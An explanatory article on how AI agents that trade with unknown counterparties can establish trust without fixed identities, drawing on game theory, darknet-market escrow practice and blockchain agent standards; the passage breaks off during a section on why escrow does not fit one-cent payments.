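# How AI agents can establish trust with each other without persistent verifiable identity

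## Why trust is hard when an agent can change its name

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that pursues a task over many steps. Some agents now have wallets and use them to buy data, computing time or other agents' services, and some sell services of their own. An agent often trades with another agent whose owner it cannot identify. After a bad deal, that other agent can easily drop its name and return under a new one. Economists and computer scientists studied this problem among people on the early internet.

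Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, give the example of a trading agent that pays outside providers for market data. Suppose such an agent finds a seller it has never dealt with, which offers a year of price records for five dollars. The agents' owners are strangers in different countries. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the money and send nothing, or send invented prices. If the seller sends the file first, it cannot take the file back, and the buyer has no remaining reason to pay. Neither owner will hire a lawyer over five dollars, even if they could find out whom to sue.

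Some things are harder to buy safely than a file. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a robot that offers another robot a fee for a nearby job. Before accepting, the second robot can pay an online agent for information on whether the fee is fair. It cannot judge that information before paying, and perhaps not afterwards either.

### Hidden quality and hidden effort

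The buyer of the price records does not know whether the seller's data are any good. The data's quality was settled before the deal began but is hidden from the buyer, a problem economists call adverse selection. The buyer also does not know whether the seller will bother to deliver once it has the money. That depends on effort the seller has yet to choose and the buyer cannot see, which is the problem of moral hazard. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) covers both problems by defining trust as a belief that the counterparty (the other side of the deal) is both competent and willing to do the job.

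Poor data and failure to deliver are separate risks, and a remedy for one may not reduce the other. A free sample gives the buyer some evidence of quality, but a seller with excellent data can still take the payment and send nothing. Withholding payment until the file arrives gives a lazy seller a reason to send it, but doesn't improve a bad file.

A record of past deals can show that a seller is skilled and deter it from behaving badly. The record is useful evidence of skill even when the seller has no plans to trade again, but it deters bad behaviour only while the seller expects to need its good name. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), the standard economic treatment of the subject, covers reputations as "motivators for good performance", but not as signals of skill. Changing names mainly weakens deterrence, because a seller that can discard its name can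 escape the harm to its reputation.

### What a name proves

A pseudonym is a name, account or cryptographic key that links a holder's deals without revealing who the holder is. On a trading platform it is usually an account. On a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, it is a wallet address tied to a pair of keys. The holder signs messages with the secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A computer can make a new pair in a fraction of a second without anyone's permission. A valid signature therefore proves that the key's holder approved the payment, but not how many other keys that holder has.

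A persistent verifiable identity is one that its holder cannot drop or replace and that others can check. An identity can have one of these properties without the other. A wallet is verifiable, since others can check who controls it, but its holder can abandon it at any time. If an agent's profile names a well-known company as its owner and nobody has confirmed this, the name is persistent, since the company cannot easily drop it, but a reader cannot tell whether the agent belongs to the company. A persistent verifiable identity need not reveal a legal name. Friedman and Resnick propose certificates that give each person exactly one identifier per community, unrelated to the person's true identity.

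Tying a reputation to an account does not stop its owner from opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick describe how eBay let users rename their accounts but carried the old feedback over to the new name. A user with bad feedback could still register again with a new email address.

Three kinds of abuse recur wherever names are cheap:

- Whitewashing is dropping a pseudonym with a bad record and starting again under a new one, the attack that Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms*, analyse. A data seller takes twenty payments, delivers nothing, and is back within the minute with an empty record and a new wallet.
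- In a Sybil attack, one party runs many pseudonyms that pose as independent parties, as when a seller opens fifty wallets and has each of them praise its service.
- An exit scam needs only one name, and a good one. A seller delivers faithfully for a year, collects a large batch of advance orders and disappears with the money.

The obvious answer is to give every agent one identity and no more. Somebody then has to hand the identities out. The computer scientist John Douceur showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, Sybil attacks cannot be ruled out except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination, as *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarises the result. Agents from different companies and countries have no such authority in common. TRM Labs, a company that analyses blockchain payments, found that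 the registries where owners can claim an agent's address are voluntary, that most participants do not use them, and that nobody verifies the claims, according to Hodge (2026), in *Who’s Actually Paying?*

### Why fixed names sustain cooperation

The standard model of the temptation to cheat is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (deliver the goods, pay the bill) or to cheat, without knowing the other's choice. Friedman and Resnick use these payoffs, with the row player's listed first:

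| | Other cooperates | Other cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Cheat | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

A player scores one point more by cheating, whatever the other side does. Cheating earns 2 instead of 1 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −1 against a cheat. Two players who meet once and reason this way both cheat and get 0, though each would have had 1 if both had cooperated. In the five-dollar deal, one side moves first, so only the side that moves second can cheat a partner who has already done its part. A buyer who foresees the cheating does not pay, so no trade takes place and neither side gains.

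Repeated interaction changes the incentives. In Friedman and Resnick's model, players from a large population meet in random pairs each round. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and are replaced by new ones, so a player lasts 1/α rounds on average. Everyone can look up how each name has behaved. A name with no record is a newcomer, and one with a good record is a veteran. The players' rule is to cooperate with newcomers and with anyone who followed the rule in the last round, and to cheat anyone who broke it.

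If α = 0.1, a player can expect to play ten rounds. An honest player earns 1 per round, for an expected total of 10. A player who cheats in every round earns 2 in the first and nothing afterward, because later partners see the record and cheat back. A player who cheats once, then returns to good standing by cooperating for one round while the partner cheats, expects a total of 9.2. Honesty does at least as well as either kind of cheating when α is at most one half, which means players can expect at least two rounds. In that case, a fixed name and a public record are enough to keep self-interested players honest without a court.

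If players can change names for free, a cheat can take 2, discard the name, and meet the next partner as a newcomer, with whom the rule says to cooperate. As long as the others follow the rule, the cheat earns 2 in every round, for a total of 20, twice what an honest player earns. In *One-Shot vs. Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes Aleatha Parker-Wood, who says that reputation, ostracism and shaming are all "predicated on the idea that the person you're shaming will reappear". The cheat does reappear, but the other players don't recognize it under its new name.

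In theory, one rule restores full cooperation even when agents can change their names freely: everyone cooperates until anyone cheats, and then everyone cheats forever. Friedman and Resnick call this rule fragile and unrealistic. A single malicious player or typing error would end cooperation permanently. In practice, people distrust newcomers instead, which puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

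### Where agents meet strangers now

Agents find and contact one another through messaging standards, the best known of which is Agent2Agent (A2A). Google launched it in April 2025 and later gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. An agent posts an "agent card", a file in a fixed format that lists its abilities and contact address. Any other agent can look up the card and send that agent a task without a human in between, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. By April 2026 more than 150 organisations supported the standard, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026).

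A card is an agent's description of itself. Version 1.0 of A2A, from March 2026, added signed cards. A signature shows that nobody altered the card in transit, but as Hu and Rong point out, it doesn't show that the description is true.

The crypto exchange Coinbase and the internet company Cloudflare developed x402, a way to pay within an ordinary web request, according to Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up*. The buyer's software asks a server for something, such as price records. The server replies with a price and the long-unused web code 402, "Payment Required". The buyer sends the request again with a signed authorisation. A go-between called a facilitator checks the authorisation, records the transfer on a blockchain and pays the blockchain's fee. The payment is nearly always in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.

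No person approves the purchase, so there is no point at which to add a confirmation step or a hold, as Hodge notes. Developers have also been requiring buyers to pay first. When Jin and colleagues examined how projects repaired payment failures, the typical fix was to block the service until the payment had gone through, which protects the seller but leaves the buyer with the risk.

Hodge counts 198.9 million x402 settlements since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the median at one cent across 66 million payments. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million settlements on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402. About 21% were fictitious, meaning that wallets paid themselves or sent money round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a single cluster of linked wallets, so much of the traffic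 is not trade between strangers. Some of those clusters may be legitimate platforms moving their own customers' money, but the ledger can't confirm this because it doesn't show who controls a payment.

The ledger also doesn't show whether an agent or a plain script made the purchase. After screening out suspicious flows, Hodge estimates that agents accounted for between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.6 million, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million. The estimate may be low because Hodge counts an agent that keeps buying one service at one price as a script. Even so, the market in which agents pay strangers is small and young.

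The third piece is ERC-8004, a standard for Ethereum and related blockchains that went live in January 2026. In *ERC-8004*, the first draft of the standard, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) wrote that A2A "assumes trust between Server Agent and Client Agent", and they set out to provide a way to establish that trust. The standard defines three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another collects ratings from clients, and the last is meant to hold the results of independent checks on an agent's work. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) found no working copy of the last registry by mid-May 2026 and found that the ratings were cheap to forge.

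An ERC-8004 identity is a token that points to a file with the agent's description and contact addresses. The owner can transfer the token to someone else, so it can outlast any one holder. One owner can also register many identities. Xiong and colleagues found that 446 batch transactions had created 15,607 of the 32,343 agents registered on Ethereum, with up to 182 in a single transaction. A later revision of the Ethereum standard, *ERC-8004*, acknowledges that Sybil attacks remain possible and that registration cannot guarantee that "advertised capabilities are functional and non-malicious".

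Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 of these identities on 26 networks in August 2026. In May, Xiong and colleagues had counted 173,473 on three networks, and only 3% to 15% of them, depending on the network, had a valid file and a declared service. Both totals are best read as orders of magnitude, because the counts for Base are hard to reconcile, at 50,985 in May and 40,591 in August.

### Why darknet markets serve as evidence

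Agent markets are so new that they have little history to learn from, but darknet markets have more. These are websites, reachable only through anonymising software such as Tor, where vendors sell mostly illegal drugs for cryptocurrency. Silk Road, the first to become widely known, opened in 2011. Vendors and buyers know each other by pseudonym. A cheated buyer cannot go to court or the police, and no bank will reverse the payment. Yet people have sent money to strangers on these sites for years. Most of the safeguards now offered to agents, including escrow (a third party holds the payment until the goods arrive), ratings and vendor deposits, have long been used there against people with strong reasons to defeat them.

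Darknet markets are better evidence than ordinary online shops of how trust forms without outside enforcement. A buyer on eBay may trust a stranger because of the ratings, or because the card company refunds fraud and the law backs those refunds. Darknet markets have no such protections, so any trust there has to come from the market's own rules and the vendors' wish to keep their customers.

The comparison with darknet vendors is limited because they are people, and the parcels they mail are worth far more than a cent. A person running forty false personas has to answer forty inboxes in forty styles, while an agent's operator can copy the program and give each copy its own wallet.

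Speed helps agents both detect and commit fraud. A person may take two weeks to suspect that a parcel isn't coming, while an agent can find out within a second that a file is empty and warn others. But a dishonest agent can take payment from thousands of buyers in that second, and Tomašev and colleagues expect real-time human oversight to be impossible in many such cases. An agent's owner can also replace the model behind the name overnight and keep the record, whereas a human vendor with five good years behind them is usually still the same person.

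## Working out what a cheat stands to gain

A self-interested seller cheats when cheating pays, whether it is a darknet vendor or the owner of a software agent. It weighs what it can take now against what it may lose later. The comparison depends on five quantities:

- g is the gain from cheating, meaning what the seller earns beyond its honest profit before others stop dealing with it.
- d is the chance that somebody detects the cheating and can convince others of it.
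- B is the deposit, money that the seller locks up in advance and forfeits if someone catches it cheating.
- V_old is the future profit the seller can expect under its established name.
- V_new is the future profit it could expect under a fresh name.

A seller that stays honest keeps V_old. A cheat collects g and takes its chances. With probability d it loses the deposit and starts again at V_new. Otherwise it carries on at V_old as if nothing had happened. On average, honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

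g ≤ d × (B + V_old − V_new)

If buyers catch only half of all cheating, for example, the possible loss has to be at least twice the gain.

Suppose names are free, nobody asks for a deposit, and buyers treat newcomers exactly like veterans. Then B is zero and V_new equals V_old, so the right-hand side is zero and any gain makes cheating worthwhile, however good the detection. Other traders cannot fix this by punishing the old name more harshly. Ghosh and Ray (2023) point out in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* that a cheat can always leave and start again, so no punishment can make it worse off than a newcomer. Their condition for lasting cooperation is the one above with certain detection and no deposit.

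A good reputation also makes cheating more profitable. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models reputation as capital that attracts business. Clients entrust more money to an agent with better ratings and a longer record. This raises V_old, but it also raises g, because the agent can at any point take a share of the money it handles and restart under a penalised identity. An agent whose record makes it safe to trust with $10 may therefore not be safe to trust with $10,000. The same applies to a platform that holds its users' payments, where g is everything it holds.

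The condition applies only to parties that respond to profit. A saboteur or a broken program can fail a buyer even when honesty is more profitable, so a buyer also needs to know how much it could lose.

### Three deals and their exposure

Three invented deals show how far the numbers can differ. All their figures are illustrations, not measurements.

- **One-cent data calls:** a trading agent buys market prices from an unknown seller at one cent a call, making 100 calls a second.
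- **A $400 software job:** an agent hires another agent to write a program. Good work costs the seller $380, and sloppy work costs it $80.
- **A one-off $50,000 purchase:** a company's agent buys a batch of used servers from a seller it will never deal with again.

A buyer's exposure is the most it can lose to a counterparty before it can react. For a stream of small payments, this is the price times the purchase rate times the delay before the buyer notices a problem. If the data seller starts sending invented prices and the buyer takes an hour to notice, the exposure is $0.01 × 100 purchases per second × 3,600 seconds, or $3,600. If the buyer checks the data every ten seconds, the exposure is $10.

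Exposure is an upper limit on what the seller gains from that buyer. A seller that has the data gains only what it saves by not delivering it, which may be close to nothing. A fraud that never had any data keeps the whole payment as profit. A buyer that can't tell which it is dealing with should assume g is the full amount.

| Deal | Way of cheating | g | d | Loss needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
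| Data calls | Invented prices for an hour | $3,600 | 1 | $3,600 |
| Software job | Sloppy work | $300 | 0.5 | $600 |
| Server purchase | Nothing delivered | $50,000 | 0.8 | $62,500 |

The last column is g divided by d. For the servers, d is below 1 because other traders may not believe a single buyer's complaint. Suppose the server seller earns $500 a month more under its good name than under a new one, and expects to stay in business for two years. Its good name is then worth $12,000 more than a new one, so a deposit or some other safeguard has to cover the remaining $50,500.

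A seller can also cheat many buyers at once. If 1,000 buyers share the 100 calls a second equally, each stands to lose only $3.60 an hour and has little reason to investigate, but the seller still collects $3,600 an hour. Buyers who look only at their own losses will therefore underestimate the seller's incentive to cheat.

### Price premiums as bonds

A seller's name is worth protecting only if it brings in more than the cost of doing the work. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, showed that competition can remove this reason to be honest. They assumed that buyers cannot judge quality before paying, but that every customer immediately hears of every bad sale. If competition pushes the price of good work down to its cost, an honest seller makes no profit on future sales. It loses nothing by giving them up, so it cheats even though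 everyone will find out.

The remedy is a price above cost. A seller who cheats would forfeit the extra profit on each future sale, so the premium works as a bond that buyers pay for bit by bit. Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money". They expect the profits to attract competitors, who then spend money on things like a sign with the firm's name on it. Such things lose their value if the firm cheats, so the spending acts as collateral.

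Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the size of the premium. Let good work cost c and the worst work that a seller can pass off cost c₀, and let r be the interest rate over the time between sales. A cheat earns the price minus c₀ once and then leaves. An honest seller earns the price minus c on this sale and every later one. The lowest price at which honesty pays is

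p = c + r × (c − c₀)

For the software job, c is $380 and c₀ is $80. If r is 5%, the premium must be at least 5% of the $300 difference, or $15, so the price must be at least $395. A price of $400 is enough if clients notice every bad job.

Poor detection raises the premium needed to keep a seller honest. In Shapiro's model, if clients notice bad work with probability d, r/d replaces r. If they notice only half of the bad jobs, the premium has to be $30, so a price of $400 is too low. The honesty condition gives the same answer. A $20 premium on every future job is worth $400 today at 5% interest. A seller that does sloppy work saves $300 and has only an even chance of losing that $400, so it cheats. It would still not take the money and deliver nothing, because it would save $380 but certainly lose $400. The condition has to hold for every way of cheating, and the seller may be more tempted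 by the one that is harder to notice.

The premium also rises when buyers take longer to detect a problem or when sales are further apart. Minimum standards lower it. If the client's automatic tests reject any program that costs less than $280 to write, sloppy work saves only $100, and the premium needed with full detection falls from $15 to $5.

All this depends on how buyers treat newcomers. Klein and Leffler state in a footnote that a firm caught cheating "cannot begin business in this industry under a new name". Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, instead assumes that newcomers must sell at the price of the worst work, whatever they deliver. An honest newcomer would spend $380 on work that sells for $80, and later premiums would make up the $300 loss. If newcomers could charge more than $80, someone could do one sloppy job at a profit, then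 do it again under another name. Shapiro therefore describes the premium as both a deterrent to cutting quality and a repayment of what sellers invested in their reputations.

A higher price also rewards the cheat, which collects it on every extra unit it can sell before buyers catch on. Klein and Leffler calculate that at 5% interest per period, some premium will still deter cheating as long as the cheat can't expand its output by more than twenty times what it would honestly sell. They consider this a mild requirement because most producers' costs rise steeply well before that point. But a seller of software or data can send a million empty files for little more than the cost of sending one. A market can restore a limit by capping how many unchecked orders a seller may have open at once.

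### Why a known last deal is dangerous

A premium deters cheating only if the seller has future sales to lose. Suppose everyone knows that a data seller will shut down on 31 December. On that day V_old is zero, so without a deposit the seller has no reason to send real data. Buyers foresee this and do not pay for good data on the 31st. The seller then has nothing to lose by cheating on the 30th, so buyers do not pay for good data that day either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, so no trade takes place at any premium. Klein and Leffler draw this conclusion for relationships with a known end, as do Ghosh and Ray.

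The argument holds only if both sides know in advance when their dealings will end. If buyers know only that the seller will close some day, each sale could still lead to another, and the premium can keep giving the seller a reason to be honest. Some buyers will deal with a seller that has privately decided to quit, but Klein and Leffler note that buying can still be worthwhile on average. Owners of agents should therefore be wary of counterparties with a fixed budget, a fixed number of orders or an announced closing date.

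A seller that can sell its name when it leaves the market has a reason to protect the name's reputation until then. Friedman and Resnick cite a model by the economist Steven Tadelis in which private sales of names preserve cooperation. Owners could sell ERC-8004 identities too, but the highest bidder may be a cheat who wants to exploit a trusted name.

A deposit still deters cheating on the last deal because the seller wants the money back. This matters most for the $50,000 purchase, which is the only deal between that buyer and seller.

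### Starting small

Two strangers who have no deposit and no access to each other's records can still discourage cheating if every new relationship begins with little or no trade, because a cheat then has to repeat the slow start with its next partner. Kranton (1996), in *The Formation of Cooperative Relationships*, calls the trade given up at the start a "bond".

In Ghosh and Ray's setting, cheats find new partners immediately and nobody knows their past. Suppose a round of full cooperation is worth 1 to each partner, cheating brings 1 more, and each partner values the next round at 90% of the current one. If new partners cooperate fully from the start, a cheat loses nothing by switching. If new partners sit out one round first, the cheat loses 0.9, slightly less than the gain from cheating. If they sit out two rounds, the cheat loses 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, which is more than the gain.

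Kranton pointed out that any two new partners would like to skip the slow start, as long as everyone else keeps to it. If every pair skips it, a cheat loses nothing by starting again with someone new, and cooperation collapses. *Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1995) shows that the presence of some short-sighted cheats solves this problem. Each pair then has its own reason to start cautiously, since either partner may be a cheat, and this caution makes starting again a loss for everyone. Watson reached a related result for partners who are unsure of each other's motives and choose their stakes together. *Starting small and renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) shows that starting small is the only outcome that passes a strong test of whether partners would want to renegotiate. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) shows that trustworthy partners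 can establish cooperation by starting small, however pessimistic they are at first.

*Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) cites a survey in which American firms buying from poorer countries often placed small orders first and let the relationship grow. They mainly wanted to learn whether a supplier could meet their requirements on price, quality and delivery. In the paper's model, a buyer does best to place a trial order when a supplier's prospects are middling, place a large order at once when they are very good, and look elsewhere when they are poor. Trials are more worthwhile when a replacement is hard to find. Agents can look up other sellers quickly, so they have less reason to give a doubtful one a trial.

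Small first deals are less useful against an attacker who expects them. In Ghosh and Ray's simplest model, any small deal exposes short-sighted cheats because they cheat at every opportunity. A patient attacker instead delivers on the small deals and cheats on the first large one. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose capping transaction value for agents that have earned little trust, but they warn that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

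Suppose a buyer caps its first deal with a stranger at $1 and doubles the cap after each success. Nine deals at the cap total $511, and the tenth can be worth up to $512. A seller that cheats on the tenth deal can take more than it received in the first nine combined. If the honest deals were profitable, building the record cost it nothing. It can then repeat this under a new name, or under a thousand names at once.

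An old name's extra value over a new one is at most the cost of building an equally good replacement, including the profit lost while building it. If an agent can complete nine small deals in a minute, its record is worth about a minute's extra profit, so a $512 limit is far too high. It is safer to raise the limit only as fast as the cost of replacing the record rises. Because one attacker may control many new names, a buyer also needs a limit on the total amount it has at risk with newcomers.

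Slow starts hurt honest traders too. Friedman and Resnick found that a population loses more when newcomers start with low stakes than when veterans take an advantage from them directly, because the veterans gain what the newcomers lose.

### Paying in instalments

Instalments reduce what either side can lose within one job. If the client pays for the $400 program in eight equal parts, each in advance, the seller can take only $50 before the client notices that nothing has arrived. If the client pays after each part, the seller risks $50 instead.

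Both sides know the final instalment is their last deal, so the seller may take it and leave the program unfinished. If nothing else gives the seller a reason to finish, the earlier instalments break down in the same way as before. Paying in instalments still requires a good reputation, a deposit or some other safeguard, but that safeguard has to cover only $50 instead of $400.

The client must also be able to check each part. Tomašev and colleagues propose dividing a task until someone can verify the output of every piece, for example by running automated tests. They add that for short, routine and low-stakes tasks, negotiation and checking can cost more than the task is worth. For one-cent calls, an agent might check a random sample of answers and stop paying when one is wrong.

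Splitting the server purchase helps less. Ten batches would cut the exposure to $5,000 but require ten shipments and ten inspections. If the $50,000 bought a single machine, the seller could not divide it, and one side would have to trust the other with the full amount or find someone else to hold the money.

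## Holding the payment until the work is delivered

Escrow keeps the buyer's money with a third party until the seller delivers the work. As long as the third party pays out correctly, a seller gains nothing by failing to deliver. Neither trader needs a past record, and a cheat can't get the money by taking a new name. But somebody has to decide whether the work arrived and was good enough.

### How darknet markets ran escrow

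*Dealing with Uncertainty* (Eschenbaum and Liebert, 2021) describes the usual sequence. The buyer sends bitcoins to a wallet that the platform controls, and the vendor mails the parcel. When the buyer confirms that it has arrived, the platform pays the vendor. If the buyer never responds, the platform releases the money automatically after a few weeks. Platforms often offer to mediate when the two sides disagree.

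The automatic release protects vendors from buyers who have received their parcel and don't bother to confirm. But a vendor who sent nothing also gets paid if the buyer misses the deadline.

Disputes are hard to settle because the mediator never sees the parcel. The police may have seized it on the way, or the buyer may have received it and lied. Escrow therefore protects buyers partly by putting vendors at risk from dishonest buyers. Andrei, Barrera and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trust intermediary in a cryptomarket for illegal drugs* that the platform changes who has to wait for the other side but puts none of its own money at risk.

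Silk Road at first charged a flat commission of 6.23% of the price, according to *The Economic Functioning of Online Drugs Markets* (Bhaskar, Linacre and Machin, 2017). It later charged higher rates on small sales and lower rates on large ones. On the $400 software job, a 6.23% commission would be $24.92, which is more than the seller's $20 profit. The price would have to rise to about $405 for an honest seller to break even.

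### Paying trusted sellers early

Darknet vendors with good reputations often asked buyers to "finalise early", which meant paying before the goods arrived. Vendors preferred this because, while they waited, Bitcoin's price could fall, the police could seize the platform's wallet, or the operators could steal it.

Andrei and colleagues studied 30,459 drug listings on AlphaBay, a large darknet market, from 2015 to 2017. About 80% used escrow. Vendors with more repeat customers were slightly less likely to use it. An additional 305 sales to repeat customers was associated with a drop of one percentage point in the chance of using escrow. Good reviews made no consistent difference to whether vendors used it.

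Listings with escrow also made 5.4 fewer sales than listings without it by the same vendor in the same period, against an average of about 15 per listing. The researchers suggest that escrow displaces trust between traders, and they found warmer reviews after buyers paid early. But vendors may also have dropped escrow on products they already expected to sell well, which the comparison cannot rule out.

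The pattern reversed for orders above about $1,100, where escrow was associated with higher sales. This fits the honesty condition, because a vendor's reputation may be worth more than a $50 order but less than a $5,000 one. In the $50,000 server purchase, the seller's reputation provides only $12,000 of the loss needed to deter cheating, so the buyer has good reason to insist on escrow.

Buyers got only a small discount for giving up this protection. Munksgaard and Tzanetakis (2022), in *Uncertainty and risk*, tracked prices on the market Silk Road 3.1 in 2018 and 2019. Listings that required full payment in advance were about 6% cheaper for cannabis, 3% for heroin and 1% for cocaine. A 1% discount is worth taking only if paying early raises the chance of losing the whole payment by less than about one percentage point. About a third of the cocaine listings required early payment, which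 suggests that many vendors expected buyers to accept that risk.

Paying trusted sellers early removes escrow from the sellers that handle the most money and so could take the most by cheating. A buyer's agent that does this should still limit how much it has paid each one for undelivered work.

### Two keys out of three

In ordinary escrow, the platform alone controls the money. In two-of-three signature escrow, the buyer, the seller and the platform each hold a key, and any two of them can move the money.

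If the deal goes well, the buyer and seller sign and the platform does nothing. If they disagree, the platform chooses a side and signs with it. The platform cannot take the money alone unless it secretly runs the seller's account, which would give it a second key.

Few traders used this. On Empire, a market that Munksgaard and Tzanetakis also studied, it appeared in 11% of cannabis offers, 4% of cocaine offers and 1% of heroin offers. Bhaskar and colleagues think the extra transaction costs may explain why. Each side has to look after a key and sign correctly. If the buyer loses interest after the parcel arrives, the vendor still depends on the platform. Vendors also gained little by offering it, since cannabis and cocaine sold for about the same price as under ordinary escrow.

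Agents may find the arrangement more practical than people did, because software can manage keys and signatures with almost no effort. They would still need a third keyholder who can judge a dispute.

### Deposits on both sides

Some blockchain contracts are designed to work without a judge by making both parties lock up deposits. Suppose the client of the $400 software job locks $800, the price plus a $400 deposit, and the seller locks a $400 deposit. The contract pays out only when both sign, normally returning both deposits and paying the seller the price. If either party doesn't sign, all $1,200 stays locked forever.

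As before, good work costs the seller $380 and sloppy work $80. Suppose also that a good program is worth $500 to the client and a sloppy one is worth nothing.

| What happens | Client | Seller |
|---|---|---|
| Both cancel before any work | $0 | $0 |
| Good work, client signs | +$100 | +$20 |
| Good work, client never signs | −$300 | −$780 |
| Sloppy work, client signs | −$400 | +$320 |
| Sloppy work, client never signs | −$800 | −$480 |
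| No work, client signs | −$400 | +$400 |
| No work, client never signs | −$800 | −$400 |

A client does best to sign even if the program it received is bad, because signing costs it $400 and refusing costs it $800. A seller that foresees this will do sloppy work, or none. The contract keeps the seller honest only if the seller believes the client will refuse to sign for bad work even at its own expense. A person might refuse out of anger. An agent could have a fixed rule to refuse, but the seller would have to know about the rule and believe the agent will follow it.

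The locked money also lets each side extort the other. After receiving a good program, the client can demand $200 for its signature. The seller loses $180 by paying or $780 by refusing, and if it pays, the client's gain rises from $100 to $300. Without writing any code, the seller can demand the client's signature plus $200 of the client's deposit. The client then loses $600 by paying or $800 by refusing.

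Carrying out either threat would cost the extortionist $400 compared with behaving honestly or cancelling, so the victim may refuse to give in. The threat is more convincing from a party with less to lose. If the client's deposit were only $1, the client would still do slightly better by signing for good work, but it could threaten the seller with a $780 loss while risking $1.

A deadline doesn't solve the problem. If the contract returns everybody's money at the deadline, the client can take the program and wait for the refund, while a contract that pays the seller at the deadline lets the seller collect the money without delivering anything.

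### Why two strangers cannot guarantee a fair exchange

An exchange is fair if both sides end up with what they wanted or neither does. Henning Pagnia and Felix Gärtner proved in 1999 that two parties cannot, in general, guarantee a fair exchange without a trusted third party.

Each side controls only its own messages, so neither can force the other to complete an exchange. Suppose two agents swap files over the internet. One of them will receive the last piece it needs while the other is still missing something, and it can then stop sending. Sending smaller pieces reduces this advantage, but one agent still finishes first. Reputations and deposits can make stopping unprofitable, but they don't prevent it.

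The third party can stay out of a deal unless somebody complains, which saves work if most deals go well. One commenter in the developers' discussion thread *ERC-8183* argued that escrow on blockchains should work this way, with settlement as the default and nothing recorded on the ledger unless there is a dispute.

### Swaps settled by code

For some goods, a blockchain can be the third party. If both assets are on the same blockchain, one transaction can move both, and the network carries out either the whole transaction or none of it. The traders then need to trust the network and the contract's code instead of each other.

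Assets on two blockchains require more steps. Suppose one agent wants to swap digital dollars on one chain for another agent's digital euros on a second chain:

1. The dollar agent chooses a secret number and publishes its hash, a short fingerprint from which nobody can work out the number.
2. It locks its dollars in a contract that pays the euro agent for revealing the number within two days and otherwise refunds them.
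3. The euro agent locks its euros in a contract that pays the dollar agent for revealing the same number within one day.
4. The dollar agent reveals the number to collect the euros, and the euro agent copies it from the public ledger to collect the dollars.

If the dollar agent never reveals the number, both get their money back. The different deadlines give the euro agent at least a day to collect. Before revealing the number, the dollar agent can watch the exchange rate and back out if it moves the wrong way, in which case the euro agent gets its money back but has lost the time it spent waiting.

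The same method works for selling a file, with a decryption key in place of the secret number. The seller sends the encrypted file and a mathematical proof that the key matching a published hash will unlock a file that passes the buyer's test. The buyer locks the payment so that collecting it requires revealing that key, so the buyer gets the key when the seller collects the money.

Holding the payment this way works only if a program can test what was delivered. If the work is a year of price records, the program can check that the exchange signed the file. It can't check whether unsigned prices are true or whether an app is pleasant to use, so the traders still need somebody to judge those.

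### Escrow contracts for agents

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) proposed a standard form of escrow for agents in *ERC-8183*, a draft for Ethereum and related blockchains. The client creates a job, names an evaluator and locks the payment in a contract. The seller submits a reference to the finished work. The evaluator then approves the work, which pays the seller, or rejects it, which refunds the client. The draft has no process for appealing the evaluator's decision.

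Once the money is in the contract, the client cannot withdraw it before the deadline, so the provider can start work knowing the money is there. If the evaluator does nothing by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the client. An honest provider can therefore lose its whole payment because the evaluator crashed. Under the darknet rule, by contrast, the vendor was paid by default.

The client may name itself as evaluator. The provider then has no more protection than if it had agreed to be paid after delivery, because the client can take the program, reject it and recover the $400. A client could also name a second wallet of its own, which would look like an independent evaluator. A provider should find out who the evaluator is before starting work.

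The draft also allows add-on contracts called hooks. In one of its examples, a client hires an agent to convert one digital currency into another. The hook sends the client's capital to the agent, then stops the agent from submitting the job until it has deposited the converted money. The client still has to trust the agent with the capital, because if the agent keeps it and never submits, the listed recovery steps refund only the service fee.

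The evaluator can itself be a contract, which works well when a program can check the answer. *SoK: Decentralized Agent Economic Infrastructure* (2026) tests this with jobs that require the hash of a document. The evaluator contract recomputes the hash before it accepts or rejects the result. In one version, the provider can start the check itself, so it doesn't have to wait for an evaluator. The tests also cover a race in the original escrow design. After the deadline, either an approval or a refund can go through, and the earlier transaction determines who gets the money.

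### Why one-cent calls don't fit

Ramji and colleagues argue that evaluator fees and minimums such as $1 rule out this kind of escrow for typical one-cent payments. The $1 minimum comes from another part of the developers' thread, *ERC-8183*, where one developer agreed to raise the smallest job allowed in a planned system to $1. The draft standard doesn't require that minimum.

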